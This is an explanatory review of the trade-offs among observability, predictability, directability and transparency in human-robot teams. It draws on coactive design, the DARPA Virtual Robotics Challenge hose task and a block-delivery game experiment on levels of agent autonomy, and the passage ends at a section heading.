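# Trade-offs among observability, predictability and controllability in human-machine teams

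## What observability, predictability, directability and explainability mean

A human-machine team is at least one person and one machine working towards a shared goal. The machine may be a robot or software, and researchers often call it an agent when it chooses some of its own actions. Such teams work in emergency response, healthcare, manufacturing and defence. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025) name two conditions that separate teamwork from ordinary use of a machine: the activities and results of each party depend on the other, and the machine can act independently and on its own initiative. The boundary is loose in practice, because the same paper gives remote control of a robot as an example of human-machine teaming, even though such a robot shows very little initiative.

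People who work with an agent need to see what it is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability), change its course (directability) and understand its reasons (explainability). These properties depend on one another, and strengthening one may weaken another. Designers need to work out whether a given trade-off is unavoidable or comes from one particular design.

### A robot searching a building

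On 13 May 2025, the Limburg-Noord Fire Brigade in the Netherlands deployed its firefighting robot for the first time, at a fire in a large shop. The robot first sprayed water on the fire from outside, then entered areas where hazardous substances made the work too dangerous for people (Verhagen, 2026, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*). Firefighters steered it remotely. The brigade would prefer a more autonomous robot, because steering by camera becomes difficult in smoke and adds to an already heavy workload.

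Suppose such a robot is searching a smoke-filled house while a firefighter outside follows its progress on a tablet. Observability lets her see which room the robot is in, what its sensors are detecting and how much battery remains. Predictability lets her plan around it. If the robot always searches the rooms in order, she can expect it in the kitchen next and send a colleague to the other end of the house. Directability lets her send the robot to the basement instead, where a neighbour has reported a child. Explainability lets her see why the robot chose its next room. If the tablet shows that it is heading for the kitchen because its sensors have detected two people there, she can weigh that against the neighbour's report before deciding whether to override the robot.

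### From two requirements to ten challenges

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) called for two properties in machines, observability and directability. They objected to the habit of blaming "human error" when a person and a machine perform badly together. They thought many such pairings work only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate too little. Their concept of observability included what the agent would do next, which later writers treated separately as predictability.

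Two years later, *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) began from how people coordinate with each other. It gives four requirements for joint activity, meaning an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating. The participants must agree, often tacitly, to work together (a "Basic Compact"), be able to predict one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground, which is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

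Klein and colleagues derived ten challenges for designers of agents from these requirements. The table lists the challenges and shows where *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) later placed them in a model with three properties.

| Challenge | What it requires of an agent | Place in the 2014 model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Commit to the joint goals and signal when it cannot continue | Predictability, through advance agreement |
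| 2. Adequate models | Model the intentions and actions of the other participants | Predictability |
| 3. Mutual predictability | Act predictably and predict its teammates | Predictability |
| 4. Directability | Let people adjust the limits of its behaviour | Directability |
| 5. Status and intentions | Make its state, capacities and upcoming actions obvious | Observability |
| 6. Interpreting signals | Read the signals that teammates give | Observability |
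| 7. Goal negotiation | Convey and revise its goals when the situation changes | Directability in both directions |
| 8. Collaboration | Keep plans open to negotiation throughout | The whole approach |
| 9. Attention management | Point teammates to what matters without swamping them | Observability |
| 10. Cost control | Help keep down the effort of coordinating | No direct place |

The last row matters for trade-offs because sending signals, staying predictable and monitoring a partner all take time and energy, and can take too much, as Klein and colleagues point out. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address this burden directly, but they expect their method to help designers focus their effort where it is most useful.

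### The coactive system model

Johnson and colleagues borrow an example from the linguist Herbert Clark. Playing a duet differs from playing the same notes alone because each musician must also follow and influence a partner. A robot in a team likewise has requirements beyond its own task, and in the model these fall under three properties.

Observability means making the relevant aspects of one's status, and one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, visible to others. Predictability means that others can anticipate one's actions well enough to rely on them when planning their own. Johnson and colleagues include in it the ability to infer a goal from movement, which other researchers treat separately as legibility. Directability means being able to direct the behaviour of others and to take direction from them. It is the team-level counterpart of controllability and includes commands,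 suggestions and even warnings that the sender expects to change what someone does.

Each property applies in both directions between person and machine. The robot in the burning house needs to notice that a firefighter has already entered the kitchen and predict which way she will leave. It may also need to direct her, for instance by warning her that the floor ahead is unsafe. In an earlier model of collaborative control by Fong (2001), people helped machines but not the reverse. The robot could ask its operator a question, such as whether it could drive through an obstacle, and decided for itself if no answer came in time. Johnson and colleagues added help in the other direction, so that a machine can also support a person's perception, planning or decisions.

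Klein and colleagues describe an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large map that the whole staff shared. The brigade commander could see the map but not whether one particular staff member had noticed the change, so he telephoned to check. The map made the battlefield observable, but not the staff member's attention. Machines had the same problem in 2004, when, according to Klein and colleagues, few agents could read their operators' signals with any real understanding.

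A designer turns the model into a specification by stating, for each piece of joint work, who must observe, predict or direct whom or what. These statements are called OPD requirements, after observability, predictability and directability.

### Interdependence, autonomy and the person's state

OPD requirements come from interdependence, which Johnson and colleagues define as the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. A dependency is hard when the activity cannot go ahead without it. If the search robot has no arm and meets a closed door, someone else has to open it. A dependency is soft when each party could manage alone but would do better with help. The robot can search every room unaided, but a firefighter who knows the layout may save it several minutes. Progress reports and warnings are also soft dependencies. Johnson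 and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies, though they base this on observations from their own work, not on measurements.

Autonomy is how much an agent does and decides without human input. It covers both what the agent can do unaided and what others permit it to do. These can differ. For example, a robot may be able to choose which victim to carry out first, while the brigade reserves that choice for a person. Autonomy can also shift during a task. The glossary of the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes adaptive automation, which changes its own level of automation, from adaptable automation, whose level the person changes. Klein and colleagues had already noted that an agent that keeps adapting to its operator may become harder for the operator to predict.

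The remaining terms describe the person. Workload is the demand that a task places on someone, including the work of managing the agent. The National Academies adopt Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which has three parts: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. These parts resemble observability, explainability and predictability, which are properties of the working arrangement between team members rather than of one person's mind. If a tablet clearly shows the robot's position but the firefighter is looking elsewhere, the robot is observable but her situation awareness is still poor.

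Opacity means that one team member cannot stay aware of what another is doing and will do. In the standard example, which Klein and colleagues describe, highly automated flight management systems left airline pilots baffled about what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

### Where explainability fits

The 2014 model has no separate property for the pilots' "why" question. Johnson and colleagues place such questions under predictability. In a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, a science team working with a distant robot in the desert could not always tell why it had made certain decisions, and Johnson and colleagues classify this as a problem of predicting the robot. This is partly reasonable, because someone who knows an agent's reasons can often work out what it will do next. But a person may want reasons for other purposes, such as judging whether a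 decision was a good one.

Verhagen's framework distinguishes transparency from explainability. A transparent agent discloses its goals, beliefs, decisions or actions, or facts about its design, such as its intended users. Explainability means that the agent clarifies this information by adding what caused the disclosed items and how they relate to each other.

Two further terms describe the effect on the user. A system is interpretable when the user can draw meaning from what it discloses, and understandable when the user also knows how the disclosed items are connected. In Verhagen's account, a designer can vary transparency and explainability, and an experimenter can measure interpretability and understandability.

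The search robot can illustrate all the stages. If it drives to the kitchen without sending a message, the firefighter has nothing to interpret, and Verhagen classes the system as incomprehensible. If the tablet shows the decision to search the kitchen, the system is interpretable. The firefighter may guess that the robot has found something urgent, but she may be wrong. Verhagen gives the example of a robot that discloses it will save children first. Its teammate concludes that the building contains many children and few adults, when the real reason is a rule that children are the most vulnerable. If the tablet also gives the reason for searching the kitchen, the system is understandable, and the firefighter no longer has to guess.

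An extended version of the framework ties these stages to the other properties. Verhagen argues that disclosure alone makes a system controllable and directable. "Controllable" means that the person can overrule a decision, for example by switching the search from the kitchen to the basement. "Directable" has a narrower meaning than in the 2014 model. It means that the person accepts the decision and guides how the robot carries it out, perhaps by sending it in first to check that the room is safe. In this scheme, only explanation makes a system predictable and lets the person contest a decision or trace its cause.

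Verhagen presents these links as claims to be tested by experiment, and the one about predictability looks too strong. A robot that announces the next three rooms it will visit, without giving reasons, is predictable as long as it follows that plan. Verhagen concedes elsewhere in the chapter that disclosing upcoming actions counts as transparency. Explanation probably matters more when circumstances disrupt the announced plan and the firefighter has to work out what the robot will do instead.

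The National Academies define these terms differently. They use transparency as the broader term, meaning that a system is understandable and predictable, and divide it into display transparency and explainability. Display transparency is a real-time view of what the system is doing, while explainability provides the reasoning behind an action or recommendation after the fact. In fast-moving work, the committee expects people to depend on the display for immediate decisions, with explanations mainly improving their mental models for later occasions. This distinction is based largely on time, whereas Verhagen's is based on content. An experiment on "transparency" may therefore have given its participants reasons as well as facts, so readers comparing results need to check what the screen showed.

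Both kinds of information are meant to support appropriate reliance, which means the person accepts the agent's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

### The same words in control theory

Engineers use "observability" and "controllability" to name exact properties of a system's equations. In the simplest case, a list of n numbers, x, describes the system's state. The state changes according to dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where u is the input, and instruments measure y = Cx. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the system is observable if its inputs and outputs uniquely determine its starting state. This is true exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. A system is controllable when some input can steer it from any state to any other.

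*Controllability and observability*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab, sets out two strong theorems about these properties. Under duality, one system is controllable exactly when a second system, obtained by transposing the first one's matrices, is observable. Under the separation principle, an engineer whose system has both properties can design the controller and the state estimator independently. Shared terms don't make either theorem apply to a human-machine team. No matrix A describes the firefighter, and a designer can't perfect her display and controls separately, because reading the display takes attention that she also needs for steering.

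*Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) sets out the assumptions needed to apply the mathematics to a person. The machine must follow known linear equations and track its commands correctly, and the user must be able to reconstruct every displayed quantity and its rates of change. In one example, a robot moves along a line carrying a camera that turns independently, and the user must keep the robot's speed above a minimum. A display of position alone is enough, because this ideal user derives speed from the change in position. A display of acceleration and camera heading has twice as many readings but is not enough, because the user cannot derive speed from either. The example shows that more readings do not necessarily make a display sufficient, but a real operator may not work out speed from changes in position while dealing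 with a fire.

In a third usage, from software engineering, observability refers to debugging tools that let developers monitor a running system through logs, traces and metrics (*XAgen*, 2025). The term has spread to AI agents in this sense. Most of these tools are for developers, so an agent can have excellent logs and still be opaque to the person working with it.

### Sufficient, not maximal

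None of the definitions implies that more is better. Johnson and colleagues write that the designer's goal is "not to maximize or minimize OPD" but to reach a level sufficient for the interdependence relationships the team needs. They warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and note that a designer also decides what team members should not share. Vinod and colleagues use a similar idea in a mathematical method that looks for the smallest set of displayed items that still supports situation awareness and suits the user's level of trust. Users who trust the automation less are shown more information.

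How much of each property is sufficient depends on the work. A firefighter who only collects the robot's finished map needs to know when it is done and whether it missed a room. If she is sending people in behind it, she needs its position, its next move and a quick way to stop it. On this view, a trade-off between two properties does harm only when no available design provides enough of both, and losing some observability may not harm the team if enough remains. Designers have to work out the necessary level for each subtask, because Johnson and colleagues offer no general scale. Their tool for this is the interdependence analysis table.

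## How one shared task creates linked requirements

Johnson and colleagues use a blind person and a guide dog to explain why one requirement in a team leads to another. The person needs help finding a safe path because they cannot see. When the dog provides that help, the person has to tell it where to go, a requirement that exists only because the dog is guiding.

A person helping a robot has to see what the robot is dealing with, know when it will need help, and be able to change what it does next. Helping therefore requires observability, predictability and directability at once, and if a design leaves one out, the other two may be of little use.

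Johnson and colleagues built their method, coactive design, around these chains. Designers identify the requirements, choose and build mechanisms to meet them, and then check what each mechanism has changed elsewhere in the system. They usually repeat these steps several times.

### The interdependence analysis table

The designer begins with an ordinary task analysis, breaking the job into subtasks, and then lists the capacities each subtask requires, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources needed to do it competently. For example, a robot fetching a can of soda has to know where the refrigerator is and have enough battery to get there and back.

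The remaining columns show the alternatives for who could do the work. Each alternative has one performer, with the other team members listed as possible supporters. With a robot and an operator, either the robot performs and the operator supports, or the roles are reversed. The designer gives every cell one of four colours, whose meaning depends on the column type.

| Colour | In the performer's column | In a supporter's column |
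|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Help could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | The performer needs this help |
| Red | Has no capacity | Can offer no help |

If a robot can lift only 50 pounds and the box weighs more, the robot is orange as performer, and a person who can take the other end is orange as supporter. If the robot sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug and a person can point it out, the robot is yellow as performer and the person is yellow as supporter. A robot that finds the shortest route faster than a person can is green as supporter, even though the person could plan the route alone.

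The designer then looks along each row for places where one member can supply what another lacks, back up what another does unreliably, or share work that both can do. The colours show the options, and the designer chooses among them. OPD requirements come only after that choice, because they depend on which alternatives the team will use. For example, if a fire brigade decides that the robot alone will judge whether a floor is safe, no firefighter needs to see the floor for that purpose. A firefighter who has to confirm the robot's judgement, however, needs a picture of the floor and a way to stop the robot.

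Johnson and colleagues judge a mechanism mainly by whether it meets the requirement, but they also favour mechanisms that serve several relationships. Regular progress reports, for instance, show a teammate both how far the work has got and when it is finished.

In the last stage, the designer rechecks the table after adding each mechanism, because a new mechanism may remove a relationship that another part of the task relied on. This guards against what Christoffersen and Woods called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over part of a person's work without changing the rest.

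### A robot that asks about an obstacle

Fong's robot, which can ask its operator questions, is one example. It can avoid obstacles by itself but is not fully reliable at judging whether it could drive through one. In the table, the robot is yellow as the performer of that judgement, and the operator, who is better at it, is yellow as the supporter.

Once the designer decides to support this kind of help, the robot must predictably ask before it goes ahead, the operator must be able to see the obstacle, and the answer must change the robot's path. Fong met these three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question whenever the robot was uncertain.

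The arrangement needs all of these parts. Without the picture, the operator can only guess. Seeing the obstacle is pointless if the answer has no effect on the route. If the robot asks only some of the times it is unsure, the operator has to keep watching it, which the question was meant to make unnecessary. The question also gives the operator some explanation of why the robot has stopped.

One weak point in the design is the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty. A robot that confidently mistakes a rock for a clump of grass will not ask for help. A careful designer would list "recognising when help is needed" as a separate capacity and rate the robot on it.

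Fong's robot made its own decision if the operator didn't answer in time, so the dependency was soft. Making the robot wait for an answer would protect it from its own mistakes, but it would also make the dependency hard, and the operator would have to be available throughout the drive.

### Optional help among people

Many of the relationships in such a table are optional, and a small study gives some idea of how much people use them. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *RT4T*, a workshop paper from 2015, describe twelve people playing a computer game in teams of two to eight. The players collected coloured blocks from a set of rooms and delivered them in a given order. Each player could see only the room they were in, but they could talk freely. (The same researchers used the game to study how an agent's autonomy affects its human partner.)

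The players could have finished without exchanging any information about the rooms, but reports on block locations and progress typically made up about 60% of their communication. This share grew as the required order became more complex and the players' actions depended more on each other. Players mostly said where blocks were and who would do what when the order was simple, but progress updates became the most common type of message when it was complex.

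This suggests that the degree of interdependence affects what teammates need to observe, as well as how much. A display that shows the surroundings well might suit the simple version of the game but fail in the complex one, where players wanted to know how far their teammates had got. However, the evidence is thin, because the paper gives no statistical tests for this study and does not report whether teams that talked more finished sooner. The six team sizes add up to 28, so at least some of the twelve people must have played in more than one team. All the players were human, and an agent might need different messages.

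### Picking up a hose by remote control

The fullest published example of the method comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in June 2013. It was the software round of a longer contest for disaster-response robots. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas in three tasks: crossing mud, hills and debris; driving a car along a road with obstacles; and attaching a hose to a spigot, then turning a valve. Teams faced five versions of each task and had 30 minutes for each version.

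To encourage autonomous robots, DARPA delayed all communication by at least half a second and gave credit for low bandwidth use. Johnson and colleagues were on the team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which chose to accept the bandwidth penalty that came with coordination and keep its operator closely involved.

The team made a different decision for almost every row of its table for picking up the hose. The operator could do almost nothing about balance with a half-second delay, so the robot had to manage its own footsteps, and the team put a lot of work into making its walking reliable. Recognising the hose was easy for a person, and the team decided against writing software for it. Either the operator or the robot could position the hand for the grasp, but neither was fully reliable, so the team supported both options.

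Checking the grasp was harder, because the robot could not tell whether it had hold of the hose and its hand hid the hose from its own camera. The team gave the operator a three-dimensional model of the scene that was updated from the robot's estimate of its own state and could be viewed from any angle. During the five hose runs, the operator changed this viewpoint an average of 34 times per run. Although the team had added the model for observability, the operator also issued 87% of on-screen commands through it, and the rest through the robot's-eye view.

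Some ratings changed as the work went on. A remote operator cannot see the hose without a video link, so the table did not show the operator as able to recognise it until the team had a basic interface. A table that was never revised would not have included this ability.

### Automating the grasp

The grasping and lifting steps were much the same each time, and the team tried to automate them. Its developers recorded a successful sequence of actions and programmed the robot to replay it. The operator could then no longer check the grasp, and the robot had no way to check it. After many failures, the team judged the approach too brittle.

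The second version played the script one step at a time, with graphics showing the next action. The operator could now see and anticipate what the robot would do, and could verify the grasp before the lift. This better observability and predictability made failures easier to notice but no easier to fix. The robot did not always place its hand correctly, and when the operator spotted a mistake, the only remedy was to abort and write a new script.

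In the third version, the operator could edit, replay or skip the coming action. This added directability, and the team used this version in the competition. According to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's final report to the US Air Force, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), the scripts also referred to the object being handled instead of fixed positions in the room. The operator could therefore correct the object's location during the task.

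The team used about ten scripts in each of the five hose runs, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check them and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the operator recovered each time by retrying, adjusting or taking a different approach.

These counts show that the operator used the controls heavily and that recovery was a regular part of the work, but not how many failures the operator prevented, since some of the corrected steps might have succeeded anyway. Johnson and colleagues give no failure rates for the first two versions, so the only support for the improvement between versions is the developers' own account.

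Two years before the competition, some of the same researchers had described this kind of loss in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). Their example is a computer that lists options and waits for a person to ask before it selects one. If a designer lets the computer select without being asked, that one change weakens two properties. It reduces directability, because the person can no longer decide when selection begins, and transparency, because the person no longer sees the options.

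Neither loss has to be total. The computer in the 2011 example could select an option by itself and still display the others. In the hose task, the third version kept the automation but let the operator check and correct it again. The apparent conflict between automation and the other properties came largely from one design, a recording that nobody could inspect or change as it played. The third version still took up the operator's time, with nine pauses a run, but this does not seem to have slowed the team much compared with its rivals. Of the nine teams in the published results, IHMC ranked third for time saved and fourth for bandwidth saved.

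### Displays that serve several properties at once

Because the robot could not recognise the hose, the operator had to show it where the hose was. The team created a virtual hose that the operator could drag into position in the video image or the three-dimensional model. The robot then used this position to plan where to walk and stand.

The virtual hose also let the operator see and correct errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. The virtual hose's place on the screen depended on that estimate, so when the estimate was wrong, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one in the sensor data. The operator could correct the error by dragging the virtual hose back. It therefore made part of the robot's internal state both observable and directable. The operator made 34 such adjustments after the initial placements. Johnson and colleagues believe that uncorrected drift could easily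 have caused errors or stopped the team from finishing the task.

The team treated the arm similarly. Each of Atlas's arms had six joints, and people find it hard to work out which joint angles will put the hand in a given place. The operator instead dragged a virtual arm to the desired position, and the software calculated the angles and displayed the result before the real arm moved. The virtual arm was green if the position was possible and red if it was not. This one tool therefore let the operator see the arm's limits, predict what a command would do, and give the command.

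In the hose runs, the operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and set joints individually for the other 1%. Johnson and colleagues judged that the team would have failed three of the five runs without joint-level control. Designers who looked only at usage figures would have seen this control as an obvious thing to remove, but a control may be worth keeping for a few situations in which nothing else works.

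Operators on other teams had similar needs. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects reports from teams in the 2015 final, which used real robots. Across teams, operators wanted to switch quickly between several levels of control, from moving single joints to selecting whole tasks. But the paper also recommends that interfaces minimise the information shown and the options an operator must choose between. Designers could meet both aims by keeping the detailed controls available but out of the way until the operator needs them, though the paper does not test such an interface.

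### What the competition result can support

IHMC won with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of the runner-up, Worcester Polytechnic Institute, with 39. Johnson and colleagues attribute the result to resilience, since their robot fell 12 times and met many unexpected problems. In one driving run, the car left the road and the robot was jostled out of position, so it could not shift into reverse automatically. The operator could see what had gone wrong and engaged reverse another way.

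The margin is large, but the teams differed in more than their design method, so the competition does not isolate its effect. The most obvious alternative explanation is the walking software of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). IHMC says its team worked on walking first because it was already strong in walking algorithms and had extensive tools for simulating them. The published results are consistent with walking being important, because the top two teams fell least, with 12 falls each, while the other seven had between 16 and 29. Because those two fell equally often, the number of falls cannot by itself explain the 13-point gap between them. Fall counts are also only a rough guide to walking ability, since a team that gets stuck early has fewer chances to fall.

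Preparation may have mattered too. IHMC's operators trained on courses the team had made harder than the official ones, with steeper hills and a heavier hose connector. The developers also wrote a small library of emergency movements for rolling over, crawling and standing up after a fall. These movements would have helped any team recover, however it designed its interface.

The two accounts of the project also differ in emphasis. Johnson and colleagues write that the team saved time by not investing in complex perception and planning. The later report to the Air Force describes two autonomous driving systems that used the robot's cameras to map the road. The team had to abandon both because time was short and the simulator's physics caused problems, so the operator drove with the arrow keys instead. At least part of the operator's large role therefore came from circumstances, not from a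 decision made with the table.

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes a similar mechanism in software that NASA used in the next round of the contest. A person lined up a virtual valve with the robot's scan of the real one, and the software based the robot's actions on the virtual valve's position. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the mechanisms Johnson's team used without coactive design, but they claim that the method makes such solutions repeatable and gives designers criteria for judging them.

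IHMC came second in both later rounds, which makes luck less likely to explain the first result. But these placings don't show whether the method or the team was responsible, because much of the expertise and software carried over along with the method. A proper test would give comparable groups of designers the same robot and task, let only some groups use the method, and compare how well operators did with the resulting systems. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn and act in the physical world, recommends that evaluations report how long people and robots have trained together and separate the team's competence from the robot's own, neither of which the 2013 scores do.

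The case better supports a narrower conclusion about one team on one task. The operator needed to see, anticipate and change the robot's actions in quick succession, and a version of the script that was observable and predictable but not directable was inadequate.

### Costs that the table leaves out

IJtsma and Hargis (2025), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, object that coactive design does not explicitly model the work of coordinating and does not scale well to teams with many people and machines. Both objections apply to the hose task. The table can show that an operator is able to verify a grasp, but it has no column for how long that takes or what else the operator is doing. If one operator had to supervise three robots, the rating for verifying a grasp would be the same for each robot, even though the operator could not watch three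 hands at once.

The size of the table is also a problem. If designers consider every member of a team of n as a possible performer, with all the others as supporters, they must make n × n ratings for each required capacity. This is 4 for a robot and an operator, 25 for a team of five and 64 for a team of eight. Designers can leave out unlikely alternatives, but they may then miss a useful one.

IJtsma and Hargis propose a computer model that treats coordination as work in its own right. For example, the model represents an operator's awareness of the robot's battery level as a resource and includes the activity needed to keep it up to date. A simulation shows how these demands rise and fall over time. IJtsma and Hargis intend the model for exploring early designs and do not claim that it predicts how a real team will perform.

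Another drawback of directability is that people can give the wrong direction. Atkeson and colleagues found that each of the top six teams in the 2015 final had a major operator error, which led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. IHMC's robot, for example, fell on a pile of cinder blocks after taking an aggressive step. According to the institute, it fell because nobody had selected the walking configuration meant for such steps. Having that option made the robot more adaptable, but it also gave the operator one more thing to remember.

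The IA table can represent this risk if designers rate people as critically as they rate machines. They would then rate an operator under time pressure yellow for choosing a walking mode, and the robot might be able to help. Atkeson and colleagues, several of whom worked on another team's Atlas robot, describe such help from their software, which estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and stopped the robot when it seemed about to push itself over. The pause gave the remote operator time to step in and prevented several falls. The robot detected a problem that the operator had missed, and stopping made the robot easier to direct.

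### Humanoid robots in 2026

IHMC still uses coactive design. Calvert, who helped operate the institute's robot in the 2015 final, treats observability, predictability and directability as goals for a system that lets people create and edit the behaviour of humanoid robots. Before the robot moves, the operator sees a transparent copy of it carrying out the planned action, with colours marking positions the robot cannot reach. This preview extends the idea behind the virtual arm to the whole body.

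Calvert also gives directability a wider meaning. In 2013 the operator could change, repeat or skip a step in a script. In the new system, while the software is running, operators can also change how the robot identifies objects and the logic that decides what happens after a failure. People now do much of the intervention while preparing the robot for a task rather than during the task itself. Once the behaviour is ready, the robot can run it without an operator or a network connection.

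In Calvert's tests, a robot approached and opened a push door 11 times in a row and a pull door 12 times. The fastest complete passage through a door took 14 seconds. An expert needed less than two hours of active work to take a new door behaviour from an empty file to its first autonomous success. In another demonstration, a person interfered with the door and the robot retried five times before getting through, following recovery steps the developers had written in advance.

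These results suggest that designing for close human involvement does not have to limit autonomy, since the tools for inspecting and editing a behaviour also help people make it reliable enough to run on its own. As in 2013, though, the evidence is for a whole system. The robots, their balance control and their vision software had all changed since then, and Calvert did not test a version without the previews or live editing. The timings also come from an expert, so they are weak evidence of how a new operator would perform.

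Calvert's system "strives to be maximally observable, predictable, and directable", whereas the original method, by Johnson and colleagues, aimed for a sufficient amount of each. In practice, Calvert accepts less than the maximum because screen space and operators' attention are limited. Calvert suggests deciding what to show based on how far people trust each part of the system. If the robot balances dependably, its balance data can stay hidden, but an object detector that often fails should remain in full view. This rule leaves the operator with less information for noticing when a trusted part fails.

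## How machine autonomy reduces workload and hides activity

A firefighter who steers a search robot by remote control knows which room it is in because she sent it there, and she has a fair idea of where it will go next because she decides that too. If she can tell the robot to search the ground floor, she makes one decision instead of dozens, and her workload falls. But the robot now chooses the order of the rooms, and she doesn't know that order unless the robot reports it.

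When a robot takes over choosing which room to visit next, its operator saves effort but loses information she used to gather while choosing. She had to look at the map, remember which rooms were done and notice what had changed. Now she has little reason to do any of this, so a designer who wants to keep the saving has to find another way to give her that information.

Researchers describe a person in this position as "out of the loop", or outside the cycle of watching, deciding and acting. The National Academies trace the resulting mistakes to three causes. People are poor at monitoring a machine and may trust it too much, the machine may give them too little feedback, and they become less engaged when they have less to do. Better reporting directly addresses only the lack of feedback. Automation also frees people to work on something else, which makes them more likely to miss a report.

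### Self-sufficiency, self-directedness and levels of automation

Researchers divide autonomy into self-sufficiency (what the agent can do unaided) and self-directedness (what it decides for itself). In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) use these as the axes of a diagram with a different problem in each corner.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
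|---|---|---|
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: the person has to manage every step | Underuse: the agent could do more than it is allowed to |
| **High self-directedness** | Overtrust: the agent decides more than it can handle | Opacity: the agent works well alone, but its partner loses track of it |

Underuse and overtrust come from a mismatch between an agent's capability and its authority to make decisions, so a designer can fix both problems by adjusting one to fit the other. Opacity remains even when capability and authority match, and it is the typical problem with capable agents that have justifiably been given autonomy.

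Most experiments combine the two dimensions into a single scale. A level of automation, or degree of automation, describes how much of a task the machine controls. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale runs from the person doing everything to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the person. Later versions also include which stage of the work the machine takes over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out. A robot that highlights a warm shape on the camera image automates an early stage, while one that decides to drive towards the shape automates a later one.

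According to the National Academies, some researchers consider these scales unscientific and object that they treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, and that a level can change during the work. The scales can also be hard to apply. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe trying to reproduce a team of experts' ratings of the level of automation in six realistic nuclear control room scenarios. They counted and timed the automatic devices at work in each scenario, and found that they could justify almost any classification by changing the formula. Ranking the levels is easier when an experimenter builds them all into one simple task.

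### Four levels of autonomy in a block-delivery game

Johnson and colleagues did this with Blocks World for Teams, the block-delivery game used in the study of optional help among people. This time, 24 students at Delft University of Technology each played with a software agent. The game had nine rooms, and each player again saw only the room they were in. The student moved one avatar and commanded the agent, which moved the other.

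After training, every student played one round at each of four levels of autonomy.

| Level | Commands available to the person | Decisions left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single steps, such as entering a room or picking up a block | None |
| 2 | Combined steps, such as going to a room and entering it | None, apart from carrying out the sequence |
| 3 | Find a colour, or deliver a colour | Which room to search next |
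| 4 | Achieve the goal | All of them, including which colour to fetch and when |

Johnson and colleagues programmed the agent to make no mistakes so that they could rule out its errors as an explanation. It remembered everything it had seen and searched the nearest unsearched room first, as most human players do. It reported when it completed a task but gave no other information.

The students ranked the four levels of autonomy by how demanding the agent was to work with and by how aware they felt of its current and future actions. As autonomy rose, burden and awareness both fell, and the students gave fewer commands. Johnson and colleagues checked the rankings with the Friedman test, which shows whether people agree more than they would by chance. The result was 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, or loss of awareness, both above the 7.8 needed for significance. Dividing these values by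 72, the maximum for 24 people and four levels, gives Kendall's W, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1. It was 0.48 for burden and 0.69 for opacity, so the students agreed more closely about the loss of awareness than about the reduced burden.

The effect on performance is much less certain. As autonomy increased, average completion time improved and then worsened, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Completion times varied by about 160 seconds from round to round, while a typical episode of duplicated work added only about 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues also point out that 83% of the students were not fastest at the highest level of autonomy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 75% would be fastest at one of the other three levels even if autonomy made no difference.

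The agent spent far less time waiting at the higher levels, yet the team did not finish significantly sooner. This may be partly because some of the agent's extra activity was wasted. At level 4, it sometimes carried a block of the same colour as the student's, which almost never happened at the other levels. It also stopped the student from entering a room far more often. Both are coordination failures, though the duplicated blocks partly result from the study's design, since the agent could choose a colour for itself only at level 4.

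The students lost ten boxes in the whole experiment by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. Five of these losses came at level 4 and three at level 1. Johnson and colleagues blame high workload for the losses at level 1 and opacity for those at level 4. Both explanations are plausible, but ten losses are too few to establish them. If losses were equally likely at every level, there would be about an 8% chance of five or more at level 4.

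The students' opinions were clearer, with 63% saying the level 3 team had performed best and only 17% choosing level 4. They also had a significant preference for level 3 for another game. Their reasons included being able to anticipate the agent and keeping control. Some called the level 3 agent the "cleverest", although the level 4 agent could do more. Others cited low burden, even though level 4 required the fewest commands. Johnson and colleagues suggest that giving commands may not be the only burden, and keeping track of a silent agent could well be another.

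### A silent agent

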